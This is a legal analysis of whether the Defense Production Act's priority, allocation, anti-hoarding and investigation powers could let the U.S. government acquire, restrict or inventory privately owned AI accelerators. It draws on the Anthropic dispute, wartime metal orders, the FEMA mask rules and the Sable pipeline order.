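Both demands raise the disputed question of whether the Act can make a company supply something it does not offer. James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security have said it can, but he disagrees. He writes that if Congress wanted to compel companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law."

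Other critics objected to the purpose of the threat. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, described it as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture and called it probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. Senators Warren and Kim argued in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had passed the Act to mobilize the country's resources in emergencies. Some experts told the AP that using the Act this way would be unprecedented and could end up in court.

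The administration apparently dropped the DPA threat, according to Lawfare. On Friday, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, with a six-month transition during which it would keep serving the military. The later court case, in which a judge called the government's record "slim", was about the supply chain label and did not resolve the argument over the DPA.

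### Hardware that its owner never sells

Suppose the Defense Department wants to buy the data center's 100,000 accelerators and install them at a military site, so it sends a rated order to the finance company that owns them. Anthropic sold Claude to customers, but neither the finance company nor the cloud firm has ever sold an accelerator. By default, both can refuse because the order is for an item they do not supply. The cloud firm can also argue that the chips are there for its own use, although a government lawyer might answer that the people using them are its customers.

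The government could try its argument from the Anthropic dispute that a sale is merely a rental on different terms. This argument is weaker for chips than it was for Claude, since few people would say that a hotel supplies buildings just because it rents rooms.

The chips still in crates are more exposed to a priority order than they appear. A finance company that owns accelerators and lets another company operate them may well be leasing them out, and leasing is a way of supplying hardware. If the finance company regularly leases chips to cloud firms, the Defense Department could order it to lease the 10,000 crated chips on the usual terms. The department would get the chips for a few years, the company would get its rent, and the lenders would keep their liens. A lease of the chips already in racks would also have to displace the cloud firm's existing lease, which is a much larger demand.

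If the finance company offers neither a sale nor a lease, the case depends on whether Commerce can direct otherwise. A department cannot use its own regulation to give itself a power that Congress withheld, even though the regulation's wording, read alone, would let Commerce cancel every ground for refusal with a letter. So once Commerce removes the exception, the finance company's duty to sell has to come from section 101(a)(1).

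Part of that section favors the government, because the President needs to find only that the company is "capable" of performing, and a company that owns 100,000 accelerators is capable of selling them. The Transportation and Agriculture Departments use a similar test. Their rules in the Code of Federal Regulations let a company refuse a service it is "not capable" of performing, while Commerce's rule lets it refuse any service it does not perform. So at least two departments have read the Act to cover work that a company could do but normally doesn't.

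Even those two departments keep the own-use exception, and they extend it to services. A supermarket chain that hauls only its own groceries can refuse to carry government freight. Like Commerce, FEMA lets suppliers refuse orders for items they do not supply unless the agency directs otherwise, even though Baker counts FEMA among the agencies that take the broad view. When Commerce amended section 700.13 in July 2024, it left the "not supplied" and own-use grounds as they were in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). All these agencies exempt a company's own equipment by default, which makes it harder for a government lawyer to argue that Congress plainly meant to include it.

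The rest of section 101(a)(1) favors the owner. The power to compel acceptance exists "for the purpose of assuring such priority", and the company has to perform the defense contract "in preference to other contracts or orders". This describes a supplier with competing orders, and a company that sells no accelerators has no other orders for them to put behind the government's. The government's best reply is that the chips are in use under rental contracts, and a sale would take preference over those. That reading fits the text, but it would turn a rule about which customers a supplier serves first into a power to buy the supplier's equipment.

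Courts may also want clearer language before they accept so large a power. Under the major questions doctrine, judges are skeptical when an agency claims vast authority from an ambiguous statute, and the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine against the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein thinks it also favors the narrow reading of the DPA. But he notes that Congress clearly authorized some compulsion in this Act, so the doctrine would protect a distributor less than it would protect a company whose equipment the government wants to buy.

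Commerce's power to direct otherwise is more defensible in a situation between these cases. A technology company that makes accelerators only for its own use, and has 50,000 finished ones in a warehouse, is a producer with stock on hand. An order to sell some of them to the army would resemble an ordinary rated order. But an order to remove working chips from a data center would be very close to the requisition power that Congress let lapse in 1953, and a court would probably reject it.

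The usual advice to a company that objects to an order is to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which judges can grant within days. Bullock expected Anthropic to do this. Complying first is fairly safe when the order is for computing time, because the company can take its machines back if it wins. If it has already shipped 100,000 accelerators to a military base, it would have an empty building and have lost customers even if it later won.

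## Allocation orders: what they can require, and their use on existing stocks

Unlike a priority order, an allocation order doesn't need a buyer, a price or a company that can supply what the buyer wants. The power to issue one comes from section 101(a)(2), which in the U.S. Code is the second half of the sentence that creates the priority power. The President may "allocate materials, services, and facilities", and may do so "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defense.

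Section 702 of the Act defines materials, services and facilities broadly. "Materials" includes raw materials, commodities, articles, components, products and items of supply, plus the technical information and services that go with using them. "Services" includes any effort needed to develop, produce, distribute, deliver or use an industrial resource or a critical technology item, as well as construction and civil transportation. Congress added services to the allocation power only in 1991. "Facilities" includes buildings, structures and other improvements to land, and services relating to their use, but excludes farms, places of worship and private homes.

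In the data center example, the accelerators are materials, the computing time that customers rent is a service, and the building is a facility. None of the definitions depends on whether a product is new, sold or already in use. The difficulty for a government that wants installed chips is the word "allocate", which the Act doesn't define. Under Commerce's rules, an allocation order is an official action to control the distribution of materials, services or facilities for a defense purpose. In ordinary English, too, allocating something means deciding who gets how much of it and for what.

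### Set-asides, directives and allotments

In 2009 Congress required every agency with allocation power to publish standards for using it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the standards that cover accelerators (BIS 2014). The current version, in eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, provides for three types of order.

A set-aside makes a company reserve materials, services or capacity for rated orders that it has not yet received. Suppose Commerce tells the distributor to hold back 5,000 of its 20,000 accelerators until March 31. The distributor keeps them in its warehouse and pays for the space. If the Defense Department orders 3,000 in February, the distributor sells them to the department in the usual way. On April 1 it can sell the other 2,000 to anyone. A set-aside could also cover computing time, for example by making the cloud firm keep 15,000 accelerators free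 for military work.

A directive requires a person to do something or refrain from doing it. For example, under the rule it can make a company cut or halt its output of a product, forbid the company to use certain materials, services or facilities, or require it to switch them to a different purpose. Applied to AI, the first might halt production of a certain chip, the second might forbid the cloud firm to run a certain kind of training job, and the third might switch 20,000 accelerators from making advertisements to breaking codes. In each example the owner has to change what it does with its property but keeps it.

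An allotment sets the maximum quantity of something that may go to a specific defense-related use. If Commerce allotted 6,000 new accelerators to weather forecasting for the next quarter, the forecasters could buy no more than 6,000. Allotments work best when the government is dividing a known supply among many claimants, as it did with metals in the early 1950s.

### The limits Commerce has put on itself

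Commerce may use allocation orders only when priority orders can't meet a defense need, or when relying on priority orders would cause a "severe and prolonged disruption" in supplies for the normal economy. It may not use allocation orders to ration goods or services at the retail level. It must spread the burden equitably among suppliers and may not require anyone to give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. If three distributors held 20,000, 30,000 and 50,000 accelerators and the military needed 10,000 in reserve, a fair order might take 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000, respectively. An order that took all 10,000 from the smallest firm would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

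Before it allocates chips, Commerce must write a plan that includes the written finding that the program serves national defense, an account of the supply problem, and a list of what it will allocate and from whom. The plan must also give the percentages or quantities for each purpose, estimate the effect on civilian buyers, and propose ways to reduce it. An order controlling the general distribution of chips in the civilian market would need a further finding, approved by the President.

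Each order must have a start date and an end date. This is awkward for a program meant to keep chips in custody for decades, although the rule does not cap the length of an order or prevent Commerce from issuing another. Commerce can send an order to a named company or publish it in the *Federal Register* for a class of people. Publication would help with small clusters, since officials could address every owner of a certain chip without knowing who they are.

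A company that receives an allocation order has much less room to object than a supplier that receives a rated order. The allocation rules don't include the five grounds for refusing a rated order, one of which protects equipment a company keeps for its own use. A company that cannot fully comply must immediately tell Commerce why, and must comply as far as it can until Commerce changes or cancels the order. It may not raise its prices for the goods or services the order covers. Willfully disobeying an allocation order is the same crime as willfully refusing a valid rated order.

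An allocation order looks like the better tool for hardware that its owner has never offered for sale. But Commerce's requirement that orders be accepted applies only to orders the Act authorizes, and the lack of grounds for refusing an order does not broaden the meaning of "allocate."

The limits on Commerce are also easier to change than the Act. The shortage requirement, for instance, is in the regulation, not in section 101(a)(2). A President who wanted to gather chips that were not scarce could have Commerce delete the requirement, and section 709 of the Act lets an agency skip the usual public comment period in urgent circumstances. Until Commerce deleted the requirement, an owner could argue that the department was breaking its own rules.

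### Goods that already existed

The government has used allocation powers on existing goods many times, mostly during the Second World War and the Korean War. The Second World War orders came from older, broader statutes, so they are weaker evidence of what the DPA permits.

| Order | Legal basis | What owners had to do | Title and possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the DPA** | | | |
| Copper and steel freezes, from 1941 | 1940 priorities law, as amended in 1941 and 1942 | Keep the metal out of banned products | Stayed with the owner, unless it sold the metal or the government requisitioned it under another law |
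| Gold mine closures (Order L-208), 1942–45 | Same | Stop mining and keep only maintenance crews | Stayed with the owner |
| Fuel oil suspension order, 1944 | Same | Stop receiving oil for resale | The dealer lost future deliveries |
| **Under the DPA** | | | |
| Controlled Materials Plan and inventory limits, 1950–53 | Section 101 | Buy metal within an allotment and refuse excess deliveries | Changed only through ordinary sales |
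| Mask and glove export rule, from 2020 | Section 101 | Obtain approval before exporting | Customs held shipments temporarily; FEMA could buy them |
| Sable pipeline order, 2026 | Sections 101(a) and 101(c) | Operate the pipeline | Stayed with the owner |

### The wartime statutes

In May 1941 Congress let the President allocate any material that would become scarce because of defense needs. The Second War Powers Act extended this power to facilities in March 1942. Under that act, the President decided how and how far to allocate them, and could attach any conditions he thought necessary "in the public interest and to promote the national defense". Congress reused most of the act's wording on allocation in the Defense Production Act of 1950. It dropped the shortage requirement, which made the new power easier to invoke. It also dropped "in the public interest", which left national defense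 as the only permitted purpose.

The copper freeze began in October 1941, before the United States entered the war. The Office of Production Management, then the main agency for war supplies, ordered manufacturers to phase copper out of a long list of civilian products. Its successor, the War Production Board, issued a similar order for iron and steel in May 1942. Many manufacturers were left with metal they could no longer put into the products they had bought it for.

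Such a manufacturer could keep its copper, use it for something the board still allowed, or sell it to a company with an approved use. The government also set up the Copper Recovery Corporation and the Steel Recovery Corporation to buy these idle stocks. If owners refused to sell, the government could requisition the stocks under a separate law of October 1941, which required it to pay fair compensation.

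Officials thus used one law to immobilize the metal and another to take it from holdouts, which suggests they didn't think the allocation power could transfer ownership. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a government with a requisition law has good reason to use it even if another law might also work. Of these two powers, however, the DPA gives the government of 2026 only allocation.

The government did much the same to finished goods. At the start of January 1942 it stopped dealers from selling the roughly half a million new cars in stock, and two months later it began to ration them to doctors, police departments and others with an approved need. The dealers still owned the cars but had to store them until a customer arrived with a certificate. This would be a close model for a government that wanted to freeze the distributor's 20,000 crated accelerators today.

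Order L-208 went further, because it shut down working businesses. The War Production Board issued it on October 8, 1942, when copper mines were short of miners and equipment. Gold had little use in the war, so the board classified most gold mines as nonessential. It told their operators to stop breaking new ore within days and to close within 60 days, keeping only enough people on site to maintain the machinery and the safety of the tunnels. The board later restricted sales of the idle machinery as well. It revoked the order in mid-1945.

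The board never sent anyone to run the mines or remove their equipment, which helped defeat the owners when they sued for compensation. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed nothing because it had not occupied, used, or taken physical possession of the mines. The Court also accepted that the board had made a reasoned decision that gold mining was wasting equipment and labor needed elsewhere. Justice Harlan dissented because he thought the order had in effect temporarily taken the mines.

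L-208 is the best precedent for ordering the cloud firm to switch off its accelerators. For almost three years, the board stopped people from using costly private equipment where it stood, without buying it. But the board closed the mines to free miners and machinery for producing copper, which the armed forces needed. An order meant to reduce the total amount of AI computing would free nothing for defense use, except perhaps some electricity. The case is also a poor precedent for moving chips, because the Court relied on the fact that the government had left the mines in place and in their owners' possession.

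The other important wartime decision concerned L. P. Steuart & Bro., a fuel dealer in Washington, D.C. Officials found that the firm had obtained oil from its suppliers without handing over ration coupons and had delivered thousands of gallons to customers without collecting any. The Office of Price Administration, which ran rationing, barred the firm from receiving fuel oil for resale for about a year. Steuart argued that this was a punishment Congress had not authorized the agency to impose.

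In *Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the order over Justice Roberts's dissent. Justice Douglas reasoned that the power to allocate scarce oil includes the power to direct it away from a dealer who distributes it badly. He added that the President could surely "take away from a wasteful factory and route to an efficient one" a supply of material needed to make weapons. The Court might have ruled differently if officials had cut the dealer off for reasons unrelated to distributing oil efficiently.

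The remark about the wasteful factory is the strongest support in these cases for moving chips. But "take away" could mean taking goods the factory already has or cutting off its future deliveries. Steuart had lost only future deliveries, and the Court did not need to choose between the two meanings to decide the case. The Court also assumed that the material would go to a more efficient user, so the remark would support an order sending accelerators from a badly run project to a well-run military one much better than an order sending them into storage.

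A court would probably give *Steuart* real weight because Congress took most of the DPA's wording from the wartime law. How much weight is uncertain, since the justices decided the case during a world war, under a statute that allowed allocation "in the public interest."

### Metals in the Korean War

The first orders under the DPA itself came within days of its passage. On September 18, 1950, the National Production Authority, a new agency in the Commerce Department, limited how much of certain scarce materials a business could accumulate. No business could accept a delivery that would raise its stock above a "practicable minimum working inventory". For example, a factory that used 10 tons of copper a day and needed 45 days' supply to work smoothly would have to refuse deliveries once it held 450 tons, until it had used some. Because the regulation restricted deliveries, a factory that already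 held 600 tons could use up the surplus and did not have to surrender it.

The agency also regulated how owners used their metal. In 1951 it banned copper from several hundred civilian products, as the wartime agencies had done, but under section 101 rather than a wartime statute. The bans could apply to copper that a manufacturer already had on its shelves, so the government has read the DPA from the start as letting it restrict how people use their own property.

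The Controlled Materials Plan, which began in July 1951, covered steel, copper and aluminum. Each quarter, government departments estimated how much metal their programs and industries would need. A central agency compared these estimates with the expected supply and gave each department a share. The departments divided their shares among manufacturers. A tank builder with an allotment of 1,000 tons of steel might keep 700 and pass 300 to the firm that made its gun mounts. Each firm put its allotment number on its orders, and the mills filled those orders ahead of others.

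An allotment was permission to buy. A tank builder still had to pay the mill for steel, which passed from one private company to another without the government owning it. Because the plan controlled nearly all new supply of three basic metals, officials could cut off metal for a low-priority use within a few months without entering a factory.

That method would work less well for accelerators. A car plant stops when its steel runs out, whereas an accelerator keeps working for years after its owner buys it. If Commerce began allotting every new chip in the United States today, the 80,000 accelerators that customers rent in the example data center would keep running. Allotment could stop the data center from growing and keep chips away from new projects, but it would not affect hardware already in racks unless the government also limited how that hardware is used.

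From 1950 to 1953 the government also had Title II, which let it requisition property. It could allocate new metal, ban some uses of old metal and, in principle, seize what it still lacked. It therefore did not need to use allocation orders to seize property, and the record from those years offers little support for the view that such orders can be used that way.

### Masks and gloves at the border

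The government barely used the allocation power for decades after the Cold War, then returned to it in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals were running out of protective equipment while brokers were selling it abroad. On April 3, 2020, President Trump directed FEMA to keep certain equipment in the country. FEMA's rule, *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020), took effect four days later.

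The rule is the most useful precedent under the present Act because it applied to finished goods that someone already owned. It covered N95 respirators, other disposable respirators, reusable respirators with their filters, surgical masks, and medical gloves. FEMA declared that all shipments of these goods "shall be allocated for domestic use", and no one could export them without FEMA's explicit approval.

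FEMA cited section 101 of the DPA as its main authority, together with section 704, which lets officials make rules to carry out the Act. It had no general rules for allocation orders at the time, so it issued this order as a separate regulation. It skipped public comment, saying the emergency left no time for it. President Trump had already made the civilian-market finding for medical supplies in March.

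Suppose a broker sent a million surgical masks to the port of Los Angeles for a buyer in Europe. Customs officers had to detain the shipment and notify FEMA, which then had three options for all or part of it:

1. Let it go. The masks continued to Europe and the broker completed its sale.

2. Return it for domestic use. The broker got its masks back and could look for an American buyer, but could not send them abroad.

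3. Issue a rated order. FEMA bought the masks, and the carrier delivered them to FEMA or wherever it directed.

FEMA could also split the shipment, for example by buying 600,000 masks, returning 300,000 and releasing 100,000. It promised a decision within a "reasonable" time but set no deadline. It considered whether Americans needed the goods, their quantity and quality, whether a ban would disrupt supply chains at home or abroad, and whether the seller might be hoarding or price-gouging. It also weighed humanitarian needs and diplomatic relations.

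The allocation order stopped the mask exports, and while Customs held the masks, the owner kept title but not possession. If FEMA wanted the masks for itself, it used a separate power, the priority power, which made the broker a supplier to the government. A broker could hardly object that it didn't sell masks, since it was exporting them to fill an order. Under the 2020 rule, the government therefore acquired existing goods, but only by buying them from people who were already selling them.

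FEMA paid nothing to return a shipment, and the rule provided no payment to a broker that lost its European customer or had to accept a lower price at home. Elsewhere, FEMA said the rule "only prohibits conduct, namely certain exports", to explain why it would not force companies to spend money. That description is accurate for the allocation half of the rule, but it somewhat understates a rule that let officers hold a private shipment for as long as a decision took.

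A company that broke the rule faced the DPA's usual penalties. Anyone who knowingly smuggled the goods out of the country could also get up to ten years in prison under a separate export law. The export law was probably the more effective deterrent, because a container of masks was worth so much that spring.

### How the exceptions worked

From the start, FEMA exempted American manufacturers' shipments to long-standing foreign customers from review. A manufacturer qualified if it had held continuous export agreements with those customers since at least January 1, 2020, and had distributed at least 80 percent of its domestic production of the item in the United States over the previous 12 months. FEMA could waive the exemption and review a shipment if national defense required it.

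Two weeks later, FEMA added ten more exemptions in a separate notice, *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020). They included charitable donations, shipments to Canada and Mexico, and transfers from a company's American sites to its own facilities abroad. The original rule had applied to "all shipments", whether or not they were sales. FEMA evidently thought that section 101 let it stop a company from moving its own property out of the country, but chose to exempt those transfers.

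The rule was due to expire on August 10, 2020. FEMA's *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce and Critical Health and Medical Resources* (2020) extended it to the end of the year and revised the list. State, local, tribal and territorial governments were still asking for more than 6 million N95 respirators, 28 million surgical masks, 139 million nitrile gloves and 11 million gowns. FEMA kept surgical N95s, masks and nitrile gloves on the list, and added gowns. It removed latex and vinyl gloves, industrial N95s, other disposable respirators and reusable respirators, because supply had caught up or few governments were asking for them.

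FEMA tied the restriction to a measured shortage and lifted it item by item as the shortage eased. It extended the rule once more in *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce and Critical Health and Medical Resources* (2020), published at the end of December. It also kept the rule separate from the government's campaign against hoarding, in which agents seized masks inside the country under a different section of the Act.

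### What a similar rule would do to chips

A rule modeled on FEMA's could declare that accelerators "shall be allocated for domestic use". If the distributor tried to ship its 20,000 chips to a customer overseas, Customs would hold them. The Defense Department could buy the ones it needed and return the rest. The government can already restrict chip exports under export-control law, so the rule's main benefit would be the chance to buy the chips while they were held at the port.

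The rule would also apply if the cloud firm tried to send used accelerators to its own data center in Norway, unless officials copied the exemption for transfers within a company. Officials could block that shipment even if the firm had never sold a chip. The firm's sales history would matter if the government tried to buy the accelerators, because the purchase would need a rated order, which the firm could refuse for the usual reasons.

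The FEMA rule is a much weaker precedent for chips that stay where they are. It applied only to shipments headed for the border, so owners could avoid it by not exporting. It did not affect N95s that a hospital kept in storage or a distributor left in a U.S. warehouse. The government would go well beyond the rule if it entered a data center, disconnected working equipment and moved it elsewhere. A plan to retire accelerators would also have the opposite purpose from the rule, which was meant to let Americans use the masks.

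One part of the rule does support a broader reading of the Act. Officials treated a limit on where goods could go as a form of allocation, even when they named no recipient. If "for domestic use" is a valid allocation, a government lawyer could propose "for use only in registered facilities". An owner could keep its chips under such an order and would have to move them only if it wanted to go on using them. The lawyer would still need to explain which national defense requirement the restriction met.

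### The Sable pipeline order

The most prominent recent allocation order concerns equipment that can't be moved. In March 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Sable Offshore to restart its pipeline, relying on both halves of section 101(a) and on the energy power in section 101(c). The Department of Energy's *Pipeline Capacity Prioritization and Allocation Order* (2026) directs the company to "immediately prioritize and allocate" transportation services on the line. Sable has to start carrying oil from its offshore field, accept contracts as long as the pipeline has room, and report the volumes each month.

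The order also binds Sable's customers. Anyone who wants to move oil from the field must use the pipeline before turning to trucks, ships or another pipeline. An equivalent order for AI might make developers rent computing time at approved data centers before they used any others. That would concentrate the work at a few sites without moving any chips, but the owners of chips elsewhere could still put them to other uses.

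Wright's order has no end date and lasts until the conditions behind it abate or Sable is told otherwise. Commerce's rules would not allow an open-ended order for chips. The order is less restrictive in other ways, since Sable still owns and operates the pipeline and negotiates its own contracts. Sable's lawyers had also requested the order in a December 2025 letter, because the company wanted help against California regulators who were blocking the restart. The Office of Legal Counsel based its advice on the facts in that letter and noted that it could not verify them.

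Two federal judges in the same California district have since considered the order. On July 14, Judge Dolly Gee dismissed Sable's suit against Santa Barbara County over permits for the pipeline, but allowed the company to refile. According to Goldberg, she found that Sable had shown no existing contracts or orders that would have to give way to those the government favored, and she thought it appeared to be a legal error to argue that the Act could operate without such contracts or orders. She was discussing the priority power, but her reasoning suggests that calling an order an "allocation" may not free the government from showing what it is allocating, and between whom.

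Judge Stephen Wilson took a broader view in his August ruling, finding that the Act implicitly includes the power to override state law. He also changed a 2020 court settlement that set the terms for reopening the pipeline. *Court allows Sable Offshore to keep carrying oil* (Farah, 2026) reports that a federal pipeline agency will now supervise the settlement in place of California's fire marshal, who could previously veto a restart. If Wilson's reading of the Act stands, a state could not easily use its own permit rules to protect a data center from a valid federal order.

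California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The appeal may settle whether orders of this kind override state law, but it is unlikely to settle how much an official can demand of an unwilling owner, since Sable wanted its pipeline running as much as the government did. Meanwhile the administration is preparing to issue more of these orders. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), an interim rule scheduled for publication on December 4, 2026, gives that department its own procedures for allocation orders on energy, copied with small changes from the Energy Department's.

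## Powers against hoarding and powers to demand information

FEMA's export rule did not cover masks that stayed in the United States. For those, the government used section 102 of the DPA, which makes it a crime to hoard materials the President has designated. In the best-known case, federal agents found a private stockpile in late March 2020, and health departments were receiving the masks within days. The government might hope to obtain AI chips stored in a warehouse the same way.

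### What section 102 forbids

Section 102, titled *Hoarding of designated scarce materials* in the U.S. Code, applies only to materials the President has designated. He can designate a material if it is already scarce or if hoarding would threaten its supply, and he must publish the designation in the *Federal Register*. After that, nobody may accumulate the material "in excess of the reasonable demands of business, personal, or home consumption", or accumulate any amount of it to resell "at prices in excess of prevailing market prices".

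Accelerators would be easy to designate while buyers are waiting months for them. Section 102 does not mention national defense or require the civilian-market finding. On March 23, 2020, President Trump delegated the power over medical supplies to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and two days later the department listed 15 categories, from N95 respirators to ventilators. Its *Notice of Designation of Scarce Materials or Threatened Materials* (2020) also covered essential components and was to last 120 days. A similar notice for AI could list memory chips and network switches along with the accelerators. President Biden revoked the HHS delegation in 2024, but a President could designate chips directly or delegate the power to Commerce.

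A designation does not make existing stocks illegal. Carpenito, who led the Justice Department's task force on hoarding, and Grippo, one of its regional coordinators, discuss the mask cases in *An Inside Look At DOJ Fight Against COVID-19 Price-Gouging* (2020). They write that the government had to prove that the defendant acted willfully and accumulated at least some of the goods after the designation. A company that bought 100,000 accelerators last year and buys no more after the designation has therefore not committed the offense.

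Section 103 sets the penalty, as it does for refusing a rated order. The fine can be much larger than the section's $10,000, because a general federal sentencing law allows up to $200,000 for a company convicted of this kind of misdemeanor, or twice the gain or loss from the crime. The Justice Department's *Brooklyn Company Sentenced for Price Gouging KN95 Masks During COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a fine of $314,165 and a year's probation. A businessman from Troy, New York, who had bought about 125,000 masks, received three years' probation, according to the department's *Troy Businessman Sentenced for Hoarding and Price Gouging Facemasks*.

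Section 102 has no clause that lets officials take, buy or move the hoarded goods, and it sets no price for them. Its last sentence preserves the government's powers under section 101, so officials who want the goods can still use a priority or allocation order.

### The masks from Brooklyn

In mid-March 2020, a New Jersey doctor paid a Brooklyn seller about $12,000 for masks and gowns, roughly 700 percent more than usual, according to an FBI affidavit. The doctor collected his last order from a warehouse that he thought held enough supplies to equip an entire hospital. When two FBI agents questioned the seller outside his home on March 29, he allegedly coughed toward them and denied having large quantities of supplies.

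Prosecutors charged him with assaulting federal officers and making false statements, charges his lawyer denied. They did not charge him with hoarding, as the lawyer pointed out to Mallin (2020) in *Medical supplies seized from alleged price gouger to be distributed to hospitals*. The sales to the doctor took place about a week before HHS designated the masks, so those sales alone would have been a poor basis for a section 102 case.

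The FBI found the stockpile on March 30. It contained about 192,000 N95 respirators, 598,000 medical gloves, and 130,000 other items such as surgical masks, gowns and bottles of sanitizer. On April 2 the Department of Justice announced that HHS had used the DPA to order that the supplies "be immediately furnished to the United States". HHS inspected them and sent them to the health departments of New Jersey, New York State and New York City. HHS said it would pay the owner the supplies' pre-pandemic fair market value.

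Official accounts differ on which part of the Act HHS used. The announcement did not name a section. *The Defense Production Act (DPA) and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Cecire and Peters, 2020), written for Congress two weeks later, attributes both the seizure and the redistribution to the section 102 notice. But Carpenito, whose task force had coordinated the investigation, wrote with Grippo that HHS had ordered the supplies to "be sold to the U.S."

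An order to sell is much more likely to have rested on section 101. President Trump had given HHS the section 101 powers over medical supplies on March 18, and the seller's business was selling masks. David Kaufman, a former FEMA official, told Talking Points Memo in *What Power Does The Federal Government Really Have To Seize Medical Supplies?* that the government tends to use priority ratings to make companies sell what it needs. Attorney General William Barr's March 24 memo (Department of Justice, 2020) also treated section 102 as a basis for criminal charges. When Barr wrote about seizing medical supplies, he cited a different law, the Stafford Act.

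Only the price does not fit an ordinary rated order. Rules like Commerce's would normally require the government to meet a supplier's regular terms, and this seller's recent price was several times the old one. HHS may have refused to treat an inflated price as a regular term. No court ruled on this, so the case is weak evidence that the government can choose its own price.

The FBI located the stockpile through an ordinary criminal investigation, which gave the government temporary control of the masks. Investigators would typically have held the goods as evidence for longer, according to Mallin. The forced sale under the DPA order gave the government the right to distribute them, so HHS could do so quickly.

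Without a forced sale, the goods can take much longer to reach anyone. In April 2020, postal inspectors searched a Long Island shopkeeper's store under a warrant and his warehouse with consent. They seized 23 pallets holding more than 100,000 face masks and 500,000 pairs of gloves. He became the first person in the country charged with violating the Act. According to the Department of Justice's *Long Island Man Agrees to Donate Personal Protective Equipment*, he settled the case by agreeing to donate equipment worth more than $450,000. The hoarding charge gave prosecutors leverage to negotiate the donation but did not itself require it.

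A similar operation could work against the distributor in the example. Agents could find its 20,000 accelerators, and the Defense Department could order some of them under a priority rating. But the department could place that order without a hoarding investigation, because selling chips is the distributor's business. Section 102 would mainly add the threat of prosecution.

### Can a company hoard chips that it is using?

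If Commerce designated accelerators as scarce, Section 102 would apply differently to the example data center's 80,000 rented chips, 10,000 idle chips and 10,000 chips in crates.

The 80,000 rented chips are very hard to call excessive, because customers are paying for them, which is about the best evidence of business demand there is. The cloud firm needs all of them to meet its contracts, unlike a mask hoarder, who holds more masks than he could wear.

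The words "in excess of" suggest that Congress was concerned with quantity. An official might argue that "reasonable" also covers what the chips are for, and that nobody reasonably needs 80,000 of them to build a dangerous model. The word can have that meaning, but judges tend to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor. In his memo, Barr told prosecutors to leave alone "businesses acquiring materials reasonably needed for their own use". A later attorney general could drop that policy, but it shows how the department understood the law when it last used it on a large scale.

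Idle chips are easier to challenge as hoarding, but probably not by much. Data centers keep spare machines for breakdowns and busy periods, so a firm with 10 percent of its accelerators idle would have a good explanation, though a weaker one if half its chips had sat unused for a year.

Whether the crated chips count as hoarded depends on the owner's plans. Suppose that after the designation the finance company buys 30,000 more accelerators, bringing its total in crates to 40,000, but the site will have power and space for only 15,000 of them over the next year. The other 25,000 look like a surplus, and the company knew the rule when it bought them. This would be the government's strongest hoarding case against a data center owner. Suppliers would have to be careful too. Bloomberg Government's *Feds Seize PPE Using Unlitigated Hoarding Statute* (2020) notes that the DPA regulations forbid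 sellers from delivering goods to anyone they have reason to believe will hold them in violation of the Act.

Even then, the company could comply by selling the surplus, leasing it out or finding a site with more power, all of which would put stored chips to use. Section 102 is a poor tool for reducing AI computing because it penalizes owners for leaving chips unused.

The resale test is more relevant to the distributor. If it bought accelerators at $31,000 each to resell at $60,000 while its competitors charged $33,000, it could be committing a crime. If every distributor charged $60,000, this one could argue that $60,000 had become the prevailing price, a term the Act doesn't define. In the mask cases, prosecutors compared a seller's prices with those of established manufacturers and distributors, most of which had barely raised their prices. The test has little bearing on the cloud firm,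 which rents out its chips rather than reselling them.

It is uncertain how a court would decide any of this. Bloomberg Government found no case from the Act's first 70 years that interpreted the hoarding rule in any depth. It asked what would happen if a hospital thought it needed more masks than the administration thought it did, and a cloud firm could ask the same about chips. The two convictions and the Long Island agreement do not answer that question, since both convicted defendants had pleaded guilty.

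Two other provisions might help the government move the surplus. Section 706 lets the President ask a judge for an injunction or other order to enforce the Act, and a judge might order the finance company to get rid of its 25,000 extra chips, though the company could presumably choose the buyer. Section 102 also lets the President set conditions on accumulating more than a business reasonably needs. Congress added that sentence in 1951 so that some businesses could keep large inventories of critical materials, but officials could try to use it to restrict inventories instead, by allowing a surplus only at a registered site. That condition would be a fairly natural fit for the 25,000 chips in crates, but it would not apply to the 80,000 in use, because the President may set conditions only on the excess.

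### What officials may ask and inspect

Section 705 is more useful to a relocation program. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the President can demand information and reports from any person, make them keep records, take sworn testimony, and inspect their "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". The section sets no minimum size, so officials could send the same questions to a company with 100,000 accelerators and to a laboratory with 17.

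Information demanded under section 705 must be "necessary or appropriate" for enforcing or administering the Act. A survey meant only to prepare for removals that the Act doesn't authorize would be hard to justify under that standard. But in 2003 Congress amended the section to let the President use it to study whether American industry can support national defense. A count of the country's accelerators would easily qualify as such a study, regardless of how officials later hope to use the results.

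The government must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. A company can usually supply certified copies and keep the originals. If it ignores a subpoena, a court can order it to comply and punish continued refusal as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, with the same maximum penalties that section 103 sets for hoarding.

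Inspectors could visit the example data center, count the racks and compare serial numbers with the owner's list. If the owner refused to let them in, they would probably need a warrant. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors generally need one to enter a private business without consent. Such an administrative warrant is easier to get than a criminal one because the inspectors don't have to show that anyone has broken the law.

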